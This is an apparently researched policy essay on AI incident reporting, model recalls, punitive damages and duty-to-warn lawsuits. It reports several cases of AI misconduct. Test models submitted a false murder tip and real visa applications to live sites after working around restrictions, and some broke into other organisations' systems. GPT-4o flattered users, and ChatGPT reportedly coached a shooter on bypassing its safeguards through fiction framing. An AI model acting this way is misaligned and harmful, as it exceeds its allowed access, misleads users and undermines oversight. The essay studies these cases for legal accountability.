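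A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers similar incidents, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report them. The governor's office described the clock as starting when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The bill that legislators first passed also started the clock when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Starting the clock at determination invites the same delay as the vehicle rule, while a reasonable-belief test is closer to section 15(b).

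The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on incident reporting. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines. An initial report is due within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

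Article 73 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It has had little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Can victims sue under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, vehicle defects | A determination that a defect is related to safety, or the point when the company should have made one | 5 working days | NHTSA | About $139 million for a related series (2025) | No |
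| CPSC, section 15(b) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a hazard | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | CPSC | $17.15 million for a related series, and prison for wilful violations | No, according to most federal appeals courts that have decided |
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for an imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
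| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A determination that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act, article 55 and the code | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
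| EU AI Act, article 73 | A link, or a reasonably likely one, between the system and a serious incident | 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Authorities in the country where it happened | Set by each member state | No |

Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, and a late report could help them show carelessness. But they may have trouble learning that a report was late, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

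For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, but a single violation of SB 53 would cost at most $1 million. A developer that expects bad publicity from a report might well prefer to risk the smaller fine.

The difference in triggers seems more important. Section 15(b) applies to a dehumidifier that could catch fire, while the AI rules apply mostly after harm has occurred. SB 53's fourth category is an exception, because it can cover a model's deception before anyone is harmed. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

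In the shopping agent example, the developer's retest would be enough to start a reporting deadline like section 15(b)'s if the agent were about to buy things that could hurt people. It would not start one under SB 53 or article 55, because nobody has been hurt. If the agent later bought the peanut biscuits and the boy became ill, California could argue that the developer had lost control of a model and that this had caused an injury. The developer would answer that "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define, means something much more serious than an unwanted purchase.

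As of early December 2026, no federal law overrode the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress may still act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending federal bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

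### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one. Police later found the submission in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

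Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. The police criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Other incidents came to light the same week. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's test models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

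Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) said the cases Anthropic had identified had minimal real-world impact. The report said Anthropic had notified each government agency involved, but it did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

It is debatable when Anthropic became aware of the false tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a White House task force's statement that the company had discovered the incidents in late September. On that account, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for most of the 81 days, and the company told the police roughly one to two weeks after discovering it. But Anthropic ran the test itself and could have checked sooner what its model had submitted to real websites.

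Checking for past incidents is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that it discovered only in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan selected. The search found no more cases as serious as the first four.

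If the reporting deadline ran only from when an employee read the right transcript, the January incident would have gone unreported for about seven months without any breach. Starting the clock when a transcript is saved would be unreasonable with 481 million of them. The CPSC's approach is a workable compromise because it starts the clock when a company taking due care would have found the problem. A developer that lets a model submit forms on random live websites should probably check a sample of those forms within days.

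These deadlines would have produced different results for the false tip. If Anthropic discovered it in late September, a report on 7 October would probably have met a 15-day deadline like SB 53's. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline unless the company needed until 4 October to determine what had happened. Under a rule like section 15(b), Anthropic might already have been late before September.

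None of these deadlines appears to have applied to the tip. Nobody was injured, so the tip does not fit SB 53's first three categories, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic in a way that raised a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. A tip that went into a spam folder is also far from a serious incident under EU law.

The false tip did little damage, but Anthropic said that in most of the behaviour it had found, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. A model with more access could do far more harm this way. A rule triggered by evidence of a hazard would give regulators a reason to ask about this tendency while its effects are still minor.

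The White House responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The task force called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that it had not explained what would happen to a company that refused. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned an official to build a reporting system but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, three federal agencies published what Hoefer describes as voluntary guidance on handling AI incidents. The demand is not yet a legal deadline, though it may still influence companies that want good relations with the government.

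The task force asked for disclosure to the organisations affected, which SB 53 doesn't require. Under SB 53, a developer reports to a state office but doesn't have to tell the people its model has harmed. Carmakers, by contrast, have to write to owners as well as to NHTSA.

### What recalling a model would mean

For a hosted model, a recall would mean the developer stops offering the faulty version and moves users to a safer one. OpenAI did this voluntarily in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

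Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, a decision it later called wrong. No law obliged it to report the testers' concerns or withdraw the update. Public complaints were apparently enough to make it withdraw the update, but a less visible fault might not have produced any.

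Withdrawal was also unusually easy, because OpenAI still had the previous version and few people could have come to depend on one that was three days old. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o entirely with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company quickly restored the older model for paying customers. A sudden withdrawal could also break any software businesses have built around a particular version. A regulator would have to weigh that harm against the danger of leaving the model in use.

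A recall order would also have to identify every place where the model runs. Removing it from a chatbot would not stop other companies from using it through the developer's API, which lets their software send requests to the model. The model might also remain on a cloud provider's servers, or the developer's own staff might still be using it. The order should let the developer keep a secure copy, because investigators and plaintiffs may need to test it.

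Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. No US agency has a general power to recall AI models, and under section 11 of the Restatement, courts mostly leave recalls to regulators.

None of this works well after an open release, because people who download the weights can pass on copies. The developer can remove its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it usually can't find the existing copies or switch them off. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

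Ordinary recalls also leave many dangerous products in use. CPSC staff reported in 2017 that consumers had returned or repaired only about 6 per cent of the recalled products they owned. Those consumers had a reason to respond, because a faulty dehumidifier threatened their own homes. Someone who downloaded a model to write computer worms would ignore a recall notice, or treat it as evidence that the model can write them. A developer therefore has to look for dangerous capabilities before it publishes a model's weights.

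## How knowledge raises damages and penalties

A developer that knows its model is dangerous and does nothing may have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Regulators can also seek heavier penalties for knowing violations. Two Gree executives went to prison for such violations.

### Whose conscious disregard counts

To win punitive damages under California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Carelessness alone is not enough. Malice includes "despicable" conduct by someone who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's safety, even without intending to hurt them.

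California also limits whose state of mind can make a company liable for punitive damages. An engineer's knowledge is normally enough to make the company owe compensation, but for punitive damages an officer, director or "managing agent" must have personally acted with malice, or have authorised or approved the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine company policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough, but a manager in charge of eight shops and at least 65 employees qualified.

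If the engineer who repeated the shopping agent's test had told nobody, the injured boy's family would have a good claim for compensation but a poor one for punitive damages. Their claim for punitive damages would be much stronger if he had sent the results to the executive who decides which agents go on sale, and she had kept this one available without a warning. An employee who follows Casper's advice to put dangers in writing should therefore think about who receives the message.

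Large AI developers may find it hard to argue that only junior staff knew of a risk. Several have published safety frameworks under which senior managers decide, before release, whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. A signed decision shows that someone with authority over policy knew of the risk, though it may also show that they took it seriously.

### The Ford Pinto award

*Grimshaw* arose from a 1972 crash in which a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, roughly 50 times as much. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that sum in 1981. Gray's heirs received only compensation,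 because California does not allow punitive damages in wrongful death claims. An estate can still seek them in a separate claim that the victim could have brought if she had lived.

The appeal judges relied on Ford managers' knowledge of the failed crash tests and also on how little it would have cost the company to act. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the fuel tank safe in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour. One internal review recommended delaying a protective device for the tank until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. No federal standard for fuel tanks in rear-end crashes applied yet, but this did not protect Ford from punitive damages. In 1987 California's legislature made such awards harder to win by adding the word "despicable" to the statute and requiring clear and convincing evidence.

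Ford estimated that an $11 repair to each vehicle would cost $137 million and put the losses from the fires it would prevent at $49.5 million. It prepared this calculation for NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The calculation covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers and used the regulator's value of $200,000 per life. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford was comparing its own cost of letting Pinto drivers burn with the cost of repairing their cars. The trial judge did not let Grimshaw's jury see the calculation.

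Schwartz cleared Ford only in part. He accepted that the company had weighed safety against cost in designing the Pinto, and that the car's record on rear-end fires was worse than its overall safety record. But he pointed out that manufacturers are expected to weigh safety against cost under the law on negligence and defective design. Jurors may still be appalled to see that trade-off in writing.

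### How jurors react to a risk analysis

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested that reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) with nearly 500 jury-eligible adults. They read about a carmaker whose cars had a design fault that led to fatal fires, and decided whether to punish it and by how much. In one version, the company had not analysed the costs and benefits of a repair. In the others, it had compared the cost with the value of the lives at stake and decided against the repair. It valued a life at roughly what courts award in compensation in some of these versions, and at the much higher figure that regulators use in others.

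Most participants favoured punitive damages, typically in the millions of dollars. They tended to award more when the company had done an analysis, and still more when it had placed a higher value on life. Viscusi attributed the second increase partly to anchoring, in which people base an estimate on a number they have just seen.

The participants answered alone after reading short descriptions. Real jurors hear from defence lawyers and deliberate together, and a judge can reduce their award, as happened to Ford. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a written trade-off than of how much a company would finally pay.

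They suggest that a developer takes a serious legal risk if it records a danger, puts a price on the expected injuries and accepts them because fixing the danger would cost more. But they don't show that every written risk assessment is harmful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, points out that in *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986) the Florida Supreme Court rejected punitive damages over a fuel tank partly because Chrysler had tested and modified the car to make it safer.

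If the shopping agent's developer rejects one repair, its records should therefore show what it did instead. It would be fairly good evidence of care if they showed that retraining made the agent abandon orders, and that the developer added a payment block and warned customers. A memo that mentioned only the cost of retraining would be much harder to defend.

### Limits on the amount

The U.S. Constitution's due process guarantee limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that owed $1 million in compensation. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensation would be acceptable, and that an award equal to compensation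 may be the limit when compensation is already substantial. These limits are flexible, and the Utah Supreme Court later allowed about $9 million in the same case, nine times compensation.

Notice matters to punitive damages because ignoring a known risk can show reckless disregard for safety, which makes conduct more reprehensible. But courts also compare punitive awards with civil penalties, and this could help AI developers. A developer facing a large award in California could point to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, although that law deals mainly with transparency and reporting.

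State rules on punitive damages vary widely. California has no general cap, while Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, allows such damages only if a statute authorises them. Florida normally caps them at the greater of three times compensation or $500,000. The limit rises to the greater of four times compensation or $2 million if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and one of its policymakers actually knew that injury was highly likely. A warning that reaches a policymaker can therefore help a plaintiff both prove the claim and raise the cap.

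Insurance can weaken the deterrent by spreading the cost among policyholders. California does not let insurers cover punitive damages, and Florida forbids coverage of punitive damages imposed for a company's own wrongdoing. Some other states, including Georgia, allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

### Banner and Benavides

Two fatal Tesla crashes in Florida in 2019 led to opposite rulings on punitive damages. Both involved Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

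Tesla had received a relevant warning well before either crash. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not make rules, recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent its recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla argued that NHTSA, the regulator, had later rejected the recommendations. But the letter it cited dates from June 2020, so Tesla could not have relied on it before the 2019 crashes.

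Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway. He had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, and the car did not brake. His estate cited eight earlier Autopilot crashes and warnings from both federal agencies. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the trial judge called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's and thought it reasonable to conclude that Tesla's chief executive and engineers were "acutely aware" of the problem. The judge allowed the estate to seek punitive damages.

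A state appeals court reversed his decision in February 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, explained that Florida requires negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter. The estate had to show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Kuntz held that the evidence did not show this. He found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", that it met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it.

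In the Benavides case, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on elsewhere. The NTSB had told carmakers to fix this weakness.

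Judge Beth Bloom let the punitive claim go to trial. She reasoned that jurors could find reckless disregard for human life because Tesla had been warned, had the technology to restrict Autopilot by location, and chose not to use it. She distinguished *Banner* because the estate there had sought punitive damages at an earlier stage and because, in her view, its record lacked evidence of what Tesla knew and how it could have fixed the problem.

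Her distinction is not entirely convincing. The two sets of warnings overlapped heavily, and Banner's crash was more like Brown's than McGee's was. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that Banner's estate had made its request after discovery and supported it with evidence. The stronger distinction is that Bloom had expert evidence of an available repair, whereas Kuntz thought the estate was blaming Tesla for not providing technology that did not exist. But the trial judge in *Banner* had also criticised Tesla for failing to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and Kuntz did not address that point separately.

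Tesla also had data about McGee himself. In the three months he owned the car, it disabled Autopilot 23 times because he was not paying attention. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could restore Autopilot by putting the car in park and then back into drive. If nobody at Tesla read those records, they are weak evidence of conscious disregard, but they show that the car could detect repeated misuse. Tesla replied that it had introduced these lockouts in 2016 to keep drivers attentive, and that they showed concern for safety.

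Jurors heard only some of the evidence the plaintiffs had cited before trial. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) noted that Bloom allowed evidence of other Autopilot accidents. According to Tesla's motion, however, she excluded the NTSB's opinions and its findings on the probable cause of Brown's crash. She also ruled that Tesla's marketing was not relevant to punitive damages. The punitive damages claim therefore depended mainly on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to accidents it knew about.

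In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

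Tesla wants the court to remove or at least reduce the punitive award. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general supports Tesla and argues that any punitive award should not exceed three times Tesla's own share of compensation. The jury's punitive award is lawful only if the cap is instead three times the full $129 million in compensation, or $387 million. Tesla objects that, on this reading, a company only 1 per cent responsible for $300,000 of harm would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

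| Possible result, if Tesla remains liable | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). Leaving aside interest and legal costs, refusing the offer will have saved Tesla money only if the appeals court removes the punitive damages, cuts them to below about $17 million, or overturns the finding of liability.

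An AI developer could conclude from *Banner* that following common industry practice is a strong defence in Florida, even after several warnings. That would be troubling in a young industry, where common practice may be poor. The family in the shopping example would also struggle under Kuntz's test, because two injuries a year among thousands of failures hardly make serious injury "likely" for any one customer, even though some injury is likely among all customers.

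### What notice adds to the expected cost

A calculation shows when a warning should change the developer's decision. Suppose the shopping agent's fault injures two people a year, each injury causes $1 million of harm, and one in four victims sues. The tester's email raises the chance that a victim who sues will win from 40 per cent to 80 per cent. With the email, half of the winners also receive punitive damages of three times their compensation.

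| | Without notice | With notice, compensation only | With notice and punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a victim sues | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that a victim who sues wins | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Compensation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages | None | None | 3 times compensation, in half of wins |
| Expected cost a year | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |

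These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out legal fees and bad publicity. On these figures, the email makes the fault five times as expensive for the developer, which also affects the developer's decision about whether to test at all.

A repair that prevented all the injuries and cost $100,000 a year would save the developer money even without notice, because compensation alone would cost more. If the repair cost between $200,000 and $1 million, it would save the developer money only after notice. At $1.5 million, it would lose the developer money even after notice, although it would prevent $2 million of harm.

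With notice, the developer's expected cost is $400,000 × (1 + half the punitive multiple). Setting this equal to the cost of the repair gives the multiple needed to make the repair worthwhile:

| Annual cost of the repair | Punitive multiple needed |
|---|---|
| $600,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | 3 |
| $1.5 million | 5.5 |
| $2 million | 8 |

Florida's usual cap of three times compensatory damages would therefore not be enough to make the developer pay for the $1.5 million repair, and neither would a constitutional limit equal to those damages. A multiple of 5.5 is below ten, but a court might still reject it because $1 million in compensation is already substantial.

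*Punitive Damages* (1998), by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, gives a general reason for high multiples. If a company pays for only some of the harm it causes, total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that it is held liable. In the example, that chance is 20 per cent, so each successful victim should receive an average of $5 million. If only half of those victims receive punitive damages, those awards must be eight times compensation, the figure in the last row of the table.

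Their argument also raises a problem for notice-triggered liability. The damages multiple should be highest when a company is likely to escape liability, but an email proving knowledge makes escape less likely. Without the email, the developer would pay for only one injury in ten, so deterrence would require larger awards when victims are least able to prove conscious disregard.

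## Lawsuits over danger signs that AI companies had seen

Several current lawsuits concern whether an AI company is liable when it sees signs of danger before somebody dies but does too little about them. The largest group arose from a school shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI had already banned.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

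OpenAI admits that it had noticed Van Rootselaar eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

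Because people at OpenAI reviewed the account, the plaintiffs do not have to argue that an unread machine flag counts as knowledge. But they and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewers concluded. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. O'Leary's letter does not mention a recommendation. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province's complaint cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, so the allegation has some evidence behind it, but no court has tested it.

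The plaintiffs also differ on who overruled the reviewers. British Columbia blames OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior executives. Some of the victims' complaints attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes another executive, Jason Kwon, who called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Who made the decision could affect punitive damages, which in California depend on the conduct of senior people.

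Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made as "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

In April 2026 Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The apology was not an admission that the law had required OpenAI to do so. Victims and relatives filed seven lawsuits in California the same month, and 30 more plaintiffs sued in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

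The province itself sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and it wants a court order changing how the company detects and responds to threats of violence. By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It said the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The choice of law could matter a great deal because the plaintiffs' main precedent is Californian.

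On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. The free speech argument fits the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter better than it fits the claim that OpenAI's staff failed to warn the police.

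No ruling on dismissal had been reported by 5 December. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health. She evidently thinks the cases concern more than the decision not to call the police.

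The order also shows that a lawsuit can obtain records a company is reluctant to share. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the logs with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is separately contesting a demand by the province's privacy commissioner for documents.

### The duty in *Tarasoff*

US tort law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. Courts make exceptions for some relationships, most famously in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

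In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, they must take reasonable care to protect that person.

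California later put the duty into a statute, and therapists can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that only permit therapists to warn. Four states have recognised neither.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

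#### The relationship

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the principle could extend to AI companies because they may have special knowledge of a threat and be able to act on it. OpenAI could also control the user's access to ChatGPT, although the second account shows how limited that control was.

A later California case favours OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court refused to require non-therapist counsellors to refer suicidal people to professionals. One of its concerns was that people might stop seeking help if their disclosures could get them committed to hospital. A company whose chatbot merely resembles a therapist is in some ways closer to those pastors than to Poddar's therapist. But a court might expect more of OpenAI, which sells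 a product to hundreds of millions of people, than of pastors who offered guidance as part of their ministry.

It is also unclear whom OpenAI should have protected. Poddar's therapist knew the name of the intended victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because it could not identify the victim in advance. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will therefore have a stronger case if the logs show that Van Rootselaar named her school or a particular person before OpenAI banned her.

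#### How reliable the signs are

Predicting violence is hard even for trained clinicians, and most people who review flagged chats are not clinicians. Many users write violent fiction, ask about crimes in the news or say things in anger that they do not mean. A reviewer sees only the text and cannot question the user the way a therapist could.

OpenAI has since accepted that its old criteria were too rigid. O'Leary wrote that the company had made them more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

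This admission may help the plaintiffs, though adopting a better rule later does not prove that the earlier one was careless. The timing of the change may hurt OpenAI more. O'Leary described it as the work of the past several months, so it was probably under way before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force, a plaintiff could ask why OpenAI had not applied them to people it had recently banned for violence. Reviewing old bans would have taken far less work than reviewing every conversation. According to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026), Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March 2026 for a similar review, covering a year of flagged messages, to find cases that should go to the police.

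#### Privacy

Lior suggests that a duty to warn may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, who owe their patients strict confidentiality. US law protects chatbot conversations much less. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications, as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

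Users still have a lot to lose, even though their legal protection is weak. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a chatbot has millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch users more closely and give governments access to what they find. The concern in *Nally* also applies, since someone with violent thoughts might stop discussing them if he expected a visit from the police.

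#### Too many reports to the police

A duty to warn could also make companies report far too many people. To use invented figures, suppose a company expects to pay $100 million if it fails to report a user who then carries out an attack, and loses $1,000 in staff time and goodwill for each harmless user it reports. It would save money on average by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking exceeded about 1 in 100,000. The company would have this incentive because it would pay for missed attacks, while harmless users and the police would bear most of the burden of mistaken reports.

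OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. By contrast, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of the year, about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. An image of abuse is usually strong evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a violent conversation rarely proves that anyone intends to act. If OpenAI referred 700 such conversations a day, police could not investigate them with much care.

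Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrow duty to report that arises only after an automated system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. This would cover Tumbler Ridge and limit the number of reports. However, a company could avoid the duty by monitoring users less, a weakness Lior acknowledges in broader duties of this kind.

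#### Whether a call would have helped

Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs would have to prove that breaching it contributed to the deaths. British Columbia says that notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have prevented the shooting. But the notice would have come eight months earlier, and nobody knows what the police would have done. Poddar's therapist called the police, and Poddar still killed Tarasoff. Judging by its argument about local policing, health care and gun regulation, OpenAI may also blame other institutions if the cases reach trial.

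The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff*. The general rule that people have no duty to protect strangers applies to those who merely fail to help. A company that makes a danger worse owes reasonable care even without a special relationship. If the logs show that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar prepare, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI made the danger worse. They would also avoid some of the difficulty of proving what the police would have done, because their complaint would be about the help ChatGPT gave her.

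### Raine and Gavalas

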